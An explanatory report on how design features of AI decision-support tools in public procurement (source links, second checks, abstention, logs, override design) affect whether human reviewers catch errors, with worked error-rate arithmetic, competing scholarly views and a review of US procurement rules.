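# Design features of decision-support AI that keep human oversight effective

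## What procurement tools recommend and what counts as effective oversight

Decision-support AI is software that drafts or ranks options for a decision that a person formally makes. Doctors, judges, welfare officers and, increasingly, government procurement officials use such systems. In public procurement, the software produces many small findings. It may report that one bid is missing a certificate, that the staffing plan in another is a weakness, or that a contract signed two years ago seems to break a rule on deadlines. An official reads the draft, corrects any errors and signs the result.

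That last step is what people usually mean by human oversight, and it protects bidders and taxpayers only if the official catches the wrong statements. Software features that might make this easier include links to sources, a second check, the option of leaving a question unanswered, a log, and a sensible way to overrule the draft. Whether they do is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about how much to expect from them.

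### How a public tender runs

Public procurement is the process by which governments and state-owned enterprises buy goods, services and works. The OECD's *What is Public Procurement?* defines this process as running from the assessment of needs to the final payment. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* puts public procurement at about 13% of GDP in the organisation's member countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies.

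The European Commission's *Public Procurement Guidance for Practitioners* (2018) divides procurement into five stages. A city that wants a company to maintain its school boilers, for example, first works out what it needs, looks at the market and picks a procedure. In the second stage, it writes the specifications, the conditions for taking part and the award criteria, and publishes a contract notice. For contracts above certain values, EU law requires the city to publish this notice in the Official Journal so that companies in other member states can bid. The notice or accompanying documents must state the award criteria and their weights, and the city cannot make substantial changes afterwards unless it gives bidders more time.

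Bids then arrive by a deadline, and the city checks whether each one follows the instructions. If a bid does not, and the rules do not allow a clarification, the city rejects it and must record why. The city also checks the bidders themselves for problems such as serious failures on an earlier public contract or collusion with competitors. In the fourth stage, an evaluation committee applies the award criteria to the remaining bids, and the city documents the award in an evaluation report. The fifth stage is the contract, including its amendments, invoices and disputes.

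A losing bidder can challenge the outcome; in the United States this is called a protest. The European Union's *Public contracts*, a guide for businesses, says bidders may challenge a decision if they suspect discrimination or irregularities, and points them to the standstill period, a wait between the award decision and the signing of the contract. Auditors may also reopen the file, sometimes years later. A mistake in a compliance check can therefore lose a company the contract and undo the city's award, and the officials who made the check have to explain it to people who were not involved.

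### Where AI enters

Software suppliers have so far focused mostly on the early stages of procurement. In a 2023 mapping cited by the OECD, Guida and colleagues found that 54% of the AI functions offered by public procurement platforms support planning before the tender, 31% support the tender itself, 4% support the supply phase and 11% serve the whole cycle. These figures describe what suppliers offer and do not measure what officials use. The OECD describes AI in public procurement as fairly immature and found little research on it.

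BNR's *Sofia Municipality tests AI assistant to ensure more transparent public procurement* (2025) reports that the municipality has tested an assistant that checks technical specifications at the drafting stage for conditions that would shut out competitors. The US Army's platform, Army MAX, turns a unit's description of what it needs into a standardised requirement. Urbaniak's *ACC is changing how it buys AI services* (2026) says the system also flags missing documents and helps to build the solicitation, the American term for the package that invites bids. A contracting office then checks the draft for accuracy and posts it, Federal News Network reports. The first pilot, in May and June 2026, produced a solicitation for latrine services at a base in Virginia. The Army's contracting command declined to say how much time the tool had saved or whether it had run into bugs.

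AI has more possible uses once bids are in. *AI in Government Source Selection*, an article from George Mason University's centre for government contracting, lists tools that compare bids with the instructions, find missing elements, sort technical text by evaluation factor, point out inconsistencies and summarise long proposals. Some tools also propose strengths and weaknesses, which American agencies use to decide awards. The U.S. Army's *AI Enabled Source Selection Solution for Contract Proposal Evaluation* (2025) was a call for small companies to build prototypes of software covering everything from issuing the solicitation to making the award. In February 2026 the Army expected to fund two such tools within the fiscal year, according to *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026). The use of AI in evaluating bids has already come up in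 court, in a lawsuit over a contract at White Sands Missile Range, but the parties dispute the facts.

AI is also used to check procurement files during or after a purchase. Brazil's Comptroller General runs Alice, a system that scans bids, contracts and notices for signs of fraud and error. The OECD reports that in 2023 Alice analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits, or roughly one for every 940 acquisitions. The number of audits does not show what Alice missed, so finding that out requires checking a sample of the acquisitions that did not trigger an audit.

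Bulgaria's ODIS is closer to a tool for drafting working papers. The Bulgarian National Audit Office (BNAO) and INSAIT, a computer science institute at Sofia University, presented it as a pilot in November 2025, when it was still in training (BNAO, *The BNAO Introduces Artificial Intelligence in Public Procurement Audits*). On 5 November 2026, the office announced that auditors would start using it, according to Атанасов (2026) in *Сметната палата въвежда разработен от INSAIT изкуствен интелект при одитите*. Training for the auditors concerned was to begin the following week, and active use in 2027.

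The first module checks whether a procurement procedure was legal. According to Fakti.bg, the system first extracts the procedure's public data (requirements, contracts and participants) from the national e-procurement platform. BgGPT, a language model adapted to Bulgarian, then proposes answers to the audit questions, with arguments and references to sources. The auditor reviews them and adds documents where the file is incomplete. The system can also flag a possible departure from the Public Procurement Act, but only the auditor decides whether it is a violation. Sofia University's *INSAIT and the National Audit Office Launch an AI-Powered Public Procurement Audit* adds that the answers follow predefined control templates and that auditors can ask their own questions about the attached documents.

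ODIS is further along than most similar systems, though it may look modest beside the Army's plans. Dimitar Glavchev, president of the Bulgarian audit office, told other heads of audit offices in May 2026 that such systems were still pilots in most countries, according to 24 Chasa's *Главчев пред ОИСР*.

### Fixed rules and drafted judgements

AI procurement tools work in different ways, which matters to anyone who has to check their output. George Mason University separates them into three kinds. Rule-based checkers apply conditions written in advance, such as whether an attachment is present or the page count is within the limit. Machine-learning classifiers sort text into categories using patterns learned from examples. Generative tools write new text, such as a summary or a proposed weakness, that nobody can fully trace to a predefined rule.

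ISUN, Bulgaria's system for managing EU funds, has used preset formulas to award points on certain criteria since 2022, according to Economic.bg's *BgGPT will assist in the evaluation of public procurement*. The government plans to extend this to criteria that require reading the attached files, and is training BgGPT, a language model, for that purpose. It has not committed to a date for the first procurement evaluated this way.

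When a formula in ISUN awards the wrong points, it does so for every applicant with the same data, and a programmer can find the fault by reading the formula. A language model has no such formula to inspect. It may read four insurance certificates correctly and misread the fifth because the scan is poor or the wording is unusual. Its statement about the fifth will be worded as confidently as the others, so the reviewer has to check the original certificate to catch the error.

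Some checks require reading but not judgement. Whether a certificate covers gas boilers above a certain size has a right answer, and two careful people would probably agree on it, but there may be no right answer to whether a bidder's staffing plan is credible. An article from George Mason University lists feasibility, risk and the relevance of past performance among the assessments that depend on context and experience, and argues that the need for explanation and oversight rises as a tool moves towards them. It recommends that agencies begin with compliance checks and document handling. That seems sensible also because compliance findings are the ones whose errors people can count.

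### Counting what a review achieves

Most of the figures given for these tools concern time savings. Glavchev expects ODIS to halve a check that now takes between two days and more than a week, Fakti.bg reports; a year earlier, Sofia University spoke of cutting four days to one. Bulgarian officials estimate that automation will save nearly 80% of the time needed for checks in ISUN, according to Economic.bg. Christ reports that the Army's drafting prototypes reduce weeks to hours or even minutes. These sources hardly mention errors, but they do include assurances that people remain involved. The Bulgarian auditors keep control of all findings and conclusions, and Patrick Colleran, an Army acquisition official whom Christ interviewed, said, "We're not removing humans from the loop."

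Such assurances establish who signs, but not whether the signature changes anything. George Mason University warns of cases in which human participation "becomes largely procedural". An official can approve a thousand statements in an afternoon without opening one source document. A more useful test of oversight is how many of the tool's mistakes the person removes and how many new ones they introduce.

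Suppose five companies bid for the boiler contract and the tender documents contain 200 requirements. The tool makes one finding for each requirement in each bid, such as "insurance certificate present and valid" or "24-hour call-out not offered", which gives N = 1,000 findings. Suppose also that the tool's error rate, e, is 4%, a figure assumed for the arithmetic and not drawn from any actual product. Then 40 findings are wrong and 960 are correct, but the reviewer, the person who checks the output and may change it, does not know which are wrong.

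Two rates describe what the reviewer does. The detection rate, d, is the share of the tool's wrong findings that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of its correct findings that the reviewer wrongly changes. The reviewer corrects N·e·d mistakes and introduces N·(1−e)·f new ones, so the net gain is

Errors removed = N[e·d − (1−e)·f]

With d = 50% and f = 1%, the reviewer corrects 20 of the 40 wrong findings and wrongly changes 9.6 of the 960 correct ones, which reduces the number of errors from 40 to 29.6. (The fractional counts are averages over many such tenders.) A false override rate of only 1% cancels almost half of the benefit because there are 24 times as many correct findings as wrong ones.

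Other reviewers would do better or worse with the same tool. The rates below are again invented.

| Reviewer | d | f | Findings changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 0% | 0% | 0 | 40 |
| The reviewer above | 50% | 1% | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Accepts almost everything | 10% | 0.1% | 5.0 | 37.0 |
| Distrusts the tool | 70% | 4% | 66.4 | 50.4 |
| Changes as much as the reviewer above, but less aptly | 10% | 2.67% | 29.6 | 61.6 |

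The distrustful reviewer in the last row catches the most mistakes but leaves the city with more errors than it would have with no review. Managers and auditors who count overrides, and treat a reasonable number as proof that staff think for themselves, cannot tell this reviewer from the one who brings the errors down to 29.6. They need to estimate d and f separately, which requires knowing the right answer for at least a sample of findings.

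By the same formula, review adds more errors than it removes once f exceeds e·d/(1−e), which is about 2.1% in the example. If the supplier improves the tool until e is 1% and the reviewer carries on as before, the limit falls to about 0.5%. Review that cut errors from 40 to 29.6 would then raise them from 10 to 14.9. Reviewers therefore need to override more carefully as tools improve, although better tools still make mistakes that somebody ought to catch.

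The formula gives every error the same weight, but a wrong "not met" on a mandatory requirement may eliminate a company from the competition, while a wrong "met" on a minor one may change nothing. An agency could address this by calculating the result separately for requirements that can eliminate a bid. The formula also requires a right answer. The file shows whether a certificate is missing, but the best available yardstick for a proposed weakness in a staffing plan is probably the judgment of several experienced evaluators, who may disagree.

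The formula also doesn't show how the city would have done without the tool. The U.S. Army justified its call for prototypes by describing the current manual process as highly error-prone, because evaluators are tired, inexperienced or inconsistent. If unaided staff would have made 80 mistakes in the boiler tender, a result of 29.6 is a large improvement even with mediocre oversight, but if they would have made 20, the city has gained speed and lost accuracy. The Army's text gives no error rate for human evaluators, so it doesn't establish whether a tool would reduce mistakes. That question is also separate from the question of oversight, which is how much human review adds once the tool is in use.

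### Following too readily and rejecting too readily

The detection rate falls because of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence or to miss what the automation fails to flag. Both errors could occur in the boiler tender. The tool may report that a bid lacks an insurance certificate that is in fact on page 212 of an annex, and the reviewer may follow this wrong advice and reject the bid without searching the annex. Or the tool may mark the certificate as valid when it expired last month, and the reviewer, seeing no warning, may never open it.

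The second slip is easy to overlook in the statistics as well as on the screen, because a tool that lists only the problems it has found leaves no record of those it missed. In the running example, the tool has to judge all 1,000 points, so a missed fault appears as a wrong "met" and counts against the detection rate. This is harder to do with summaries. A hypothetical case from George Mason University involves a procurement with twenty proposals of several hundred pages each. Evaluators work from AI summaries, and a losing bidder later objects that the summary of its proposal left out important technical features deep in the text. An evaluator could verify that every sentence of that summary was true and still miss those features.

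The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the undue rejection of advice because it comes from a machine. It mainly affects the false override rate, as reviewers overturn sound findings out of distrust or to avoid seeming to have rubber-stamped them. According to the OECD, Guida and colleagues found procurement managers mostly sceptical of AI because they saw a buyer's skill as lying in negotiation and unwritten knowledge. Such scepticism need not lead to bad overrides, and the finding concerns attitudes, so it gives no value for f. But it is a reason not to assume that officials will err only by deferring to the tool.

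The same reviewer can accept too many wrong findings at one time and reject too many correct ones at another. A long run of correct findings tends to make people check less, and one conspicuous error can make them reject more than they should for some time afterwards. Experimenters have studied both tendencies, mostly outside procurement. Design changes that correct one can worsen the other, since a warning that makes reviewers more suspicious of every finding is likely to raise both d and f. The table shows a possible result. A feature that helps the reviewer tell wrong findings from right ones, or makes them easy to check, would be more useful.

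Five design features could plausibly keep human oversight effective, or at least make it possible to check afterwards whether it was. Source traceability lets the reviewer follow each statement to the passage or data it rests on, which is the purpose of the references in ODIS. Independent verification adds a second check whose errors tend not to coincide with those of the first. Abstention means the system passes doubtful questions to a person instead of answering them. An exportable event log gives auditors a time-stamped record of inputs, software versions, outputs and human actions. The design of the override determines how much time, effort and written justification a reviewer needs to change a finding, and how much to let one stand.

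## Three views of what design can do for human oversight

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much design features can improve human oversight. Some expect officials to catch a tool's mistakes if suppliers design it to be checked. Others think people supervise algorithms poorly regardless of the interface, and that a review step mainly makes a bad system look safe. A smaller group would stop asking people to review everything and would assign each kind of decision to the person or the tool, whichever makes fewer mistakes. Part of the disagreement concerns values, such as whether a person should answer for every public decision, but much of it concerns measurable facts.

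### Tools that officials can check

In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman argues for checkable tools from the standpoint of US procurement law, which she teaches at George Washington University. She imagines a source selection authority, the official who makes a contract award and must justify it, working with too few staff and close to a deadline. An AI system has rated the proposals, written the narratives and recommended a winner. The official reads its fifty-page report, sees no obvious mistake and adopts it. A losing bidder then protests. The agency can show the court which ratings the tool gave, but nobody at the agency can explain why the winner's technical advantages justified its price, and the tool's supplier controls the information that might help.

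Tillipman calls this the documentation paradox. The tool produces the narratives, tables and ratings that procurement law requires, so the file gets longer even as it contains less human judgement. An auditor who judged by length and polish would rate such a file above a page of an evaluator's rough notes, although the evaluator could probably defend the notes more easily.

Her remedy starts from the way officials already supervise people. US rules let the selecting official use other people's analyses as long as the decision represents the official's own independent judgement. If an evaluator's comment is unclear, the official can ask what it meant, and can send back a conclusion that doesn't fit the published criteria. Tillipman wants AI tools to leave officials in a similar position, and sets four conditions for their output:

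1. The tool presents its reasons in a form that people can read.
2. Those reasons follow the evaluation criteria in the solicitation.
3. Each conclusion links to the content of the proposal.
4. Evaluators can question, revise, supplement or reject the output, using their own judgement and not just tidying the wording.

Suppose the tool lists a staffing plan in the boiler tender as a weakness. To meet these conditions, it would have to state that the plan provides only one engineer at night, tie this to the published criterion on emergency response, and link to the page with the rota. An evaluator who opened the page and found a second engineer on call could reject the weakness and record why. If the screen showed only "staffing: 3 out of 5", the evaluator would have to reassess the whole plan to check the score.

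Put as an argument about catching mistakes, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials miss many of a tool's mistakes because checking takes too long or because they cannot see what a statement rests on.
2. Suppliers can make checking much easier by giving reasons, linking them to the bids and letting officials change the result.
3. Buyers can require suppliers to do this.

Conclusion: buyers who insist on these features will get oversight that corrects more mistakes.

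Tillipman's own, narrower conclusion is that an agency meeting the conditions will be better able to defend its award. She adds that suppliers cannot provide the judgement itself. She doesn't test whether officials catch more errors. A file could meet all four conditions, and perhaps satisfy a court, even if the reviewer had corrected only 10% of the wrong findings.

She also doubts that the third premise holds in the United States today. Commercial licences often restrict access to training data, model documentation and internal logs. Agencies could negotiate for more access, but federal policy steers them towards commercial products on standard terms, which leaves them little leverage.

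*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes five groups of requirements that public bodies can use to write such demands into tenders for AI systems. It draws on research about human–AI interaction, AI ethics, software requirements and public procurement.

| Group of requirements | What the buyer could specify |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | What the system must explain, to whom and at what stage |
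| Human oversight and control | Where a person must confirm, how to override or suspend a recommendation, and who receives doubtful cases |
| User competence and cognitive load | Training, clear warnings, and limits on mental effort under time pressure |
| Accountability and traceability | Logs of inputs, outputs and reasons, records of model versions, and access for auditors |
| Adaptivity and behavioural predictability | Limits on learning during use, approval of updates, and notice when behaviour changes |

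Abbasi and colleagues turn each principle into a requirement and then a contract clause. Their sample clause for a case-handling system requires that a human operator be able to override every AI recommendation and that the system log both the recommendation and the final decision. The buyer can make such a clause mandatory, award points for meeting it well, or test compliance before accepting the system. Abbasi and colleagues warn that an override may formally exist and still be unusable because the interface is poor or the staff have no time.

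The taxonomy by Abbasi and colleagues is conceptual, and they leave empirical validation to future work, so nobody yet knows whether buyers who adopt it get better oversight. The acceptance test they propose seems the most useful part because it could produce that evidence. Representative users would work through realistic scenarios before the system goes live. A city could run the test on an old tender with known answers and count how many of the tool's wrong findings its evaluators correct. If the clause requiring the test is loosely written, a supplier might satisfy it by showing that the override button works, which would tell the city very little.

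### Reviewers as a false safeguard

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is much less hopeful. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers on the subject from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful". Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can do what these documents require.

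The research Green reviews mostly suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override tools that predict a defendant's risk, but they frequently do so to detain people whom the tool would release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In several experiments, explanations did not improve people's use of algorithmic predictions, and sometimes they increased trust in wrong ones. Green also reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were an exception and overrode many of their tool's errors.

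Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial operators. Engineers automate what they can and leave people with the remaining tasks and the job of watching the machine. Watching is exhausting, and the operators no longer practise the skills they will need when something goes wrong. They therefore need more training than before, even though they seem to have less to do. An evaluator who reads five boiler bids in full every year learns what a realistic maintenance plan looks like. After several years of approving drafts, the same evaluator may be worse at noticing an unrealistic one.

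Jones, who studies technology and law at Georgetown University, applies this idea to policy and argues that lawmakers should treat people and machines as interdependent. Green goes further, noting that agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge the predictions. He thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one unaided.

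That seems right for a risk score, but less so for many procurement findings. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend, but an evaluator can open the annex and see whether the insurance certificate is there. Checking a cited page is also easier than finding it. Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions or facial recognition, and all of it predates the language models that now draft compliance findings. The evidence gives more reason to worry about judgements, such as a proposed weakness in a staffing plan, than about findings an evaluator can check against the documents.

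Green's objection about blame would hold even if reviewers were fairly good at finding errors. An agency that promises human review can promote the algorithm as better than people, then blame the reviewers when it fails. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted an algorithm as objective and precise but called it merely a "second opinion" when the public raised concerns. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but they had not chosen to use a system with that record.

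M. C. Elish, who has studied accidents in automated systems, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and deployed it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say that blame might be legitimate only when the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An official who has four hours to approve 1,000 findings has about 14 seconds for each. Better links would give that official more information but very little more time.

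*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports the concern about blame. It classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, often for reasons outside the person's control, and criticises UK and EU law for overlooking some of these failures. It recommends that lawmakers assign responsibility according to how the arrangement works, to avoid making scapegoats of reviewers.

The argument against relying on reviewers is therefore:

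1. People are poor at detecting an algorithm's mistakes, and neither training nor explanations reliably solve the problem.
2. Agencies nevertheless use the promise of human review to justify adopting algorithms.
3. When an algorithm does harm, the reviewer tends to take the blame, despite having had little influence over the system.

A requirement for human review can help agencies adopt systems that they should have improved or rejected, and can make the people in charge less accountable.

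Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than removing the reviewers or banning algorithms altogether. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the use is acceptable, how much discretion the decision requires, and what rigorous tests show about the algorithm. If the agency intended to rely on reviewers, it would also need experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, showing that people can oversee this particular algorithm and make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would then approve or refuse the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Under Green's proposal, the agency would also keep monitoring the reviewers after adoption.

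Green says it is an open empirical question how much design can improve oversight, and he thinks it is promising to ask people for a preliminary answer before they see the algorithm's. He and Tillipman disagree mainly about what an agency should have to prove before it relies on such a feature.

Crootof and colleagues object to the habit of adding a person to a system because people and machines have different strengths, though they take no side on which should decide. They call this habit the MABA-MABA trap, after a tradition dating from 1951 of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A combination of the two can also have the weaknesses of both. The person may slow the machine down and make its results less consistent, and the machine may work too fast for the person to consider the individual case.

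They recommend that lawmakers first decide what the person is for. An official who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who has to justify the decision to a losing bidder needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't necessarily need the power to change it. An official who is there only to take the blame just has to be present. Regulators should then address the whole arrangement, including the interface, training, workload and incentives, as US regulators do to varying degrees for trains, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

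Incentives can undermine human oversight even when the interface is good. Crootof and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that gives doctors a risk score for patients who may receive controlled drugs such as opioids. Its maker insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A better override screen would do little to reduce that risk. A procurement official might face a milder version of this problem if managers questioned every departure from the tool's output but never an acceptance.

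Public buyers are in a weak position to prevent such problems. The procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells (2025), in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, discusses a United Nations report which found that buyers know less about AI than suppliers do and have little time to examine suppliers' claims. He concludes that governments without the necessary capacity cannot regulate AI effectively through procurement, and he favours slower adoption and a dedicated authority to oversee AI in the public sector. Buyers' weak position is a serious problem for the approach of Abbasi and colleagues, which makes the buyer a gatekeeper, because a buyer who doesn't understand the system may accept an override or a log that would be useless in practice.

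### Dividing the work by accuracy

If reviewers are often ineffective, an agency might do better to remove them from some of the work. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) sees significant evidence that AI-based automation works in health care, transport, finance, public administration and other high-stakes fields, and is puzzled that lawmakers tend to respond by requiring a person in the loop. She wants rational rules for keeping humans out of the loop. In an earlier manuscript, which Crootof and colleagues quote, Lobel argued that the law should sometimes prohibit people from intervening, where intervention would reduce the benefits of automation and risk error and bias. Crootof and colleagues knew of no such ban in 2023.

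Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, has argued elsewhere that doctors will make many mistakes and often won't improve on medical AI. His co-author Crootof calls this outlook "Pollyannaish", but their joint article gives a reason to take it seriously. Agencies and hospitals use AI partly to find relevant factors that people would not expect, and reviewers are especially likely to reject correct results of that kind because the results look wrong. A meta-analysis of experiments on human–AI teams also found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

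Green's proposal comes close to Lobel's for some decisions. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he would let the algorithm make it entirely or mostly, and he warns that too much human involvement could worsen the results. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave it to people alone. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and an agency would add the algorithm only if research showed a benefit.

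The argument for dividing the work is:

1. On routine questions that the tool answers very accurately, a reviewer may introduce more errors than they correct.
2. Time spent on those questions is also unavailable for harder ones, where the reviewer could be useful.

Conclusion: the machine should settle the routine questions, with people concentrating on cases where evidence shows that they improve the result.

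The boiler tender, with invented rates, shows how this could work. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 findings are routine, such as whether a form is signed, and that the tool gets 1% of these wrong and 16% of the other 200. That makes 8 errors in the first group and 32 in the second, or 40 in total, as before. The reviewer again corrects half of the wrong findings and wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones.

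| Findings reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | 9.6 | 29.6 |
| Only the 800 routine ones | 4 | 7.9 | 43.9 |
| Only the 200 harder ones | 16 | 1.7 | 25.7 |

The city would have fewer errors if its reviewer checked a fifth of the findings instead of all of them. If the reviewer also used the time saved to raise the detection rate on the harder findings from 50% to 70%, errors would fall further, to 19.3.

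This calculation requires knowing which findings are hard and measuring the error rates in each group. If the city merely assumes that machines are good at signatures and people are good at staffing plans, it falls into the trap that Crootof and colleagues describe. A tool that has been reliable for years may also fail on an unusual document or after a software update, and under a strict division nobody would be reading the routine findings when that happened.

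The eight routine errors would also stay in the file. A sensible division of work would probably still send every finding that could eliminate a bid to a person, no matter how accurate the tool is. Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan as a warning, because the state had to reverse 44,000 unemployment fraud cases after its algorithm produced false accusations.

Accuracy is only one reason for involving people. Some scholars whom Crootof and colleagues discuss think that leaving an important decision about a person to a machine is an affront to that person's dignity. This argument is weaker when the decision is about a boiler company's missing form than when it is about somebody's unemployment benefit, but even the company may want an official who can explain why it lost.

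### Facts that would help to settle the dispute

The three positions imply different results when an agency adds a feature such as source links. Tillipman's condition that conclusions link to the proposals will help catch errors only if evaluators open the links and read the linked text. If they do, and correct the tool as a result, Green's pessimism about reviewers would not extend to findings that can be settled by checking a document. If seeing a link merely reassures evaluators, the feature could lower the share of errors they catch.

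The value of a second check depends on whether the two systems make their errors independently. If both misread a poor scan in the same way, they will agree, and their agreement may make the reviewer more confident in a wrong finding. If their errors rarely coincide, the reviewer could use their disagreements to decide where to look. That would strengthen the case for checkable tools, and it would also help an agency that wants to divide the work to pick out difficult findings.

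Lobel's approach also needs systems that stop when they are likely to be wrong. In the example, somebody had already sorted the findings into groups with error rates of 1% and 16%. A tool that reports the same confidence for both groups could not separate them, so some of the cases that people should decide would never reach them.

Tillipman and Abbasi et al. both value records because an agency may have to explain a decision long afterwards. Records could also protect a reviewer from unfair blame, for example by showing that the supplier had changed the model the day before or that the reviewer had 14 seconds per finding. A log that contains only the reviewer's name and a click on "accept" would make it easier to treat that person as a crumple zone.

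The most direct question is whether reviewers overrule the right findings. If they do, human review is worth having, whatever its effect on blame. If they overrule almost at random, more convenient override buttons will add errors, and Lobel has a good argument for keeping people away from routine findings.

All of these answers could change with workload. Volunteers in a trial may open every source when they have only twenty findings to check, but an official who has to clear 1,000 by Friday may open none. Green's warning would then apply even to features that had worked in the trial, because the agency could still cite them as safeguards after its reviewers had stopped using them.

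## What procurement law and AI rules require

The law does not require most of the features recommended to buyers by Tillipman and by Abbasi and colleagues in a tool that evaluates bids. American procurement law regulates the official's decision and the file that explains it, but contains almost nothing about software. The European Union's AI Act regulates software in detail, including logs and the power to override, but its strictest duties apply to a list of uses that does not include evaluating bids.

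### The American duty to decide and explain

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for US federal contracts. Under *Subpart 15.3* (2026), which covers competitive negotiated contracts, the contracting officer is the source selection authority unless the head of the agency appoints someone else. Tillipman relies on section 15.308, which requires the decision to represent the official's own "independent judgment" even when other people did the analysis. The official must compare the proposals against all the criteria in the solicitation and document the reasons for any tradeoff, such as paying more for a better technical plan, but doesn't have to quantify the tradeoff.

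Section 15.305 also requires the contract file to record the relative strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks that support the evaluation behind the decision. Some AI tools now draft these statements. The subpart allows any rating method and doesn't mention AI, so an agency may let a tool write the first version. It also doesn't require the file to show who or what wrote each entry, which page of the proposal supports it, or whether anyone checked it.

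The Army's supplement to the FAR (AFARS) goes a little further. *5115.308 Source selection decision* (2025) requires the official to write a single document that clearly explains the decision and records the reasoning behind it. The Army should be able to release that document to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress and hears bid protests.

In disputes about human evaluation teams, courts have clarified what independent judgement means. Tillipman cites *Serco v. United States* (2008) for the rule that agencies must do more than "parrot back" the strengths and weaknesses of the bids. But in *ATSC Aviation v. United States* (2019), the court said the official choosing the winning bid need not repeat the evaluators' extensive analysis or document every detail behind the choice. Officials may therefore adopt the evaluators' analysis, provided the record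 also contains their own reasoning.

A second requirement comes from general administrative law. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court required agencies to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The US Court of Federal Claims applies the same standard when a losing bidder challenges an award. Tillipman notes that *State Farm* doesn't require an agency to disclose every step of its reasoning, but she worries that lawyers will construct the connection only once a case reaches court.

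Suppose a US agency ran the boiler tender, and its tool listed as a significant weakness that one bidder had only one engineer on call at night. The official pays 5% more for a rival with better cover and gives that as the reason. The reason supports the choice on paper, but if the losing bid's rota shows two engineers, it rests on an error and the award is open to challenge. The law gives the agency a good reason to check the rota before the award, but it doesn't require a tool that makes checking easy, and the mistake will stand if nobody notices it.

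The bidder is most likely to notice a wrong finding, because it knows what the bid contained and has a motive to correct the error. If the agency holds discussions before the award, section 15.306 of the FAR requires the contracting officer to tell each bidder still in contention about its deficiencies and significant weaknesses, which would give the bidder a chance to refute a wrong finding. However, the agency can award without discussions if the solicitation said it intended to, and bidders eliminated earlier take no part in them.

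### The rewrite of the FAR

These section numbers are already out of date at many agencies. An April 2025 executive order started a rewrite of the whole FAR, and the FAR Council, which maintains it, began by publishing model texts that agencies could adopt as temporary "deviations" from the codified rules. Nearly all federal agencies have adopted them, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

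Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, told staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, to follow the new Part 15 from 3 November 2025. The Commerce Department (2025) set a later start date of 15 January 2026. Section 15.308 was still in the codified regulation in March 2026, but contracting staff at these agencies work from the replacement text.

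Edwards's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* sets the old and new tables of contents side by side, showing that the source selection decision has moved from 15.308 to 15.205. Koses's memo to GSA staff lists no changes to this decision, but he says the list is not exhaustive. This is weak evidence that the duty is unchanged, so anyone relying on the independent judgement rule should cite the wording in force at the agency concerned. Koses also tells staff with questions to upload the new text to GSAi, the agency's own chatbot, and ask it first.

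The government is now turning the temporary texts into permanent rules. In June, the White House's Office of Management and Budget announced the first of three releases of proposed rules (OMB, 2026). The proposal for Part 15 followed on 18 September, with comments due by 19 October. Wiley reports that the proposal gives no date for a final rule.

Under the proposed changes, bidders could respond to adverse information about their past performance only during "clarifications", which the contracting officer does not have to hold. If a tool attributed another company's late deliveries to a bidder, the bidder might learn of the mistake only after losing.

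Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes proposed rules for protests that a company files with the agency itself and asks someone above the contracting officer to review. The agency could give the company redacted copies of the technical evaluation of its proposal and of the source selection decision, and the company could then add grounds to its protest. This would let a company discover a weakness that the evaluation wrongly found in its proposal without going to court, although the agency could still refuse to disclose anything.

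Schwabe also describes a sunset rule, under which any FAR section that no statute requires would expire after four years unless the Council renewed it. The codified 15.308 cites no statute for its requirement of independent judgement, although a statute does require agencies to evaluate proposals only on the published factors. If the rule in 15.205 has no statutory basis either, it might eventually lapse. The *State Farm* standard is more secure because it comes from the Administrative Procedure Act.

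### Which AI counts as high-impact

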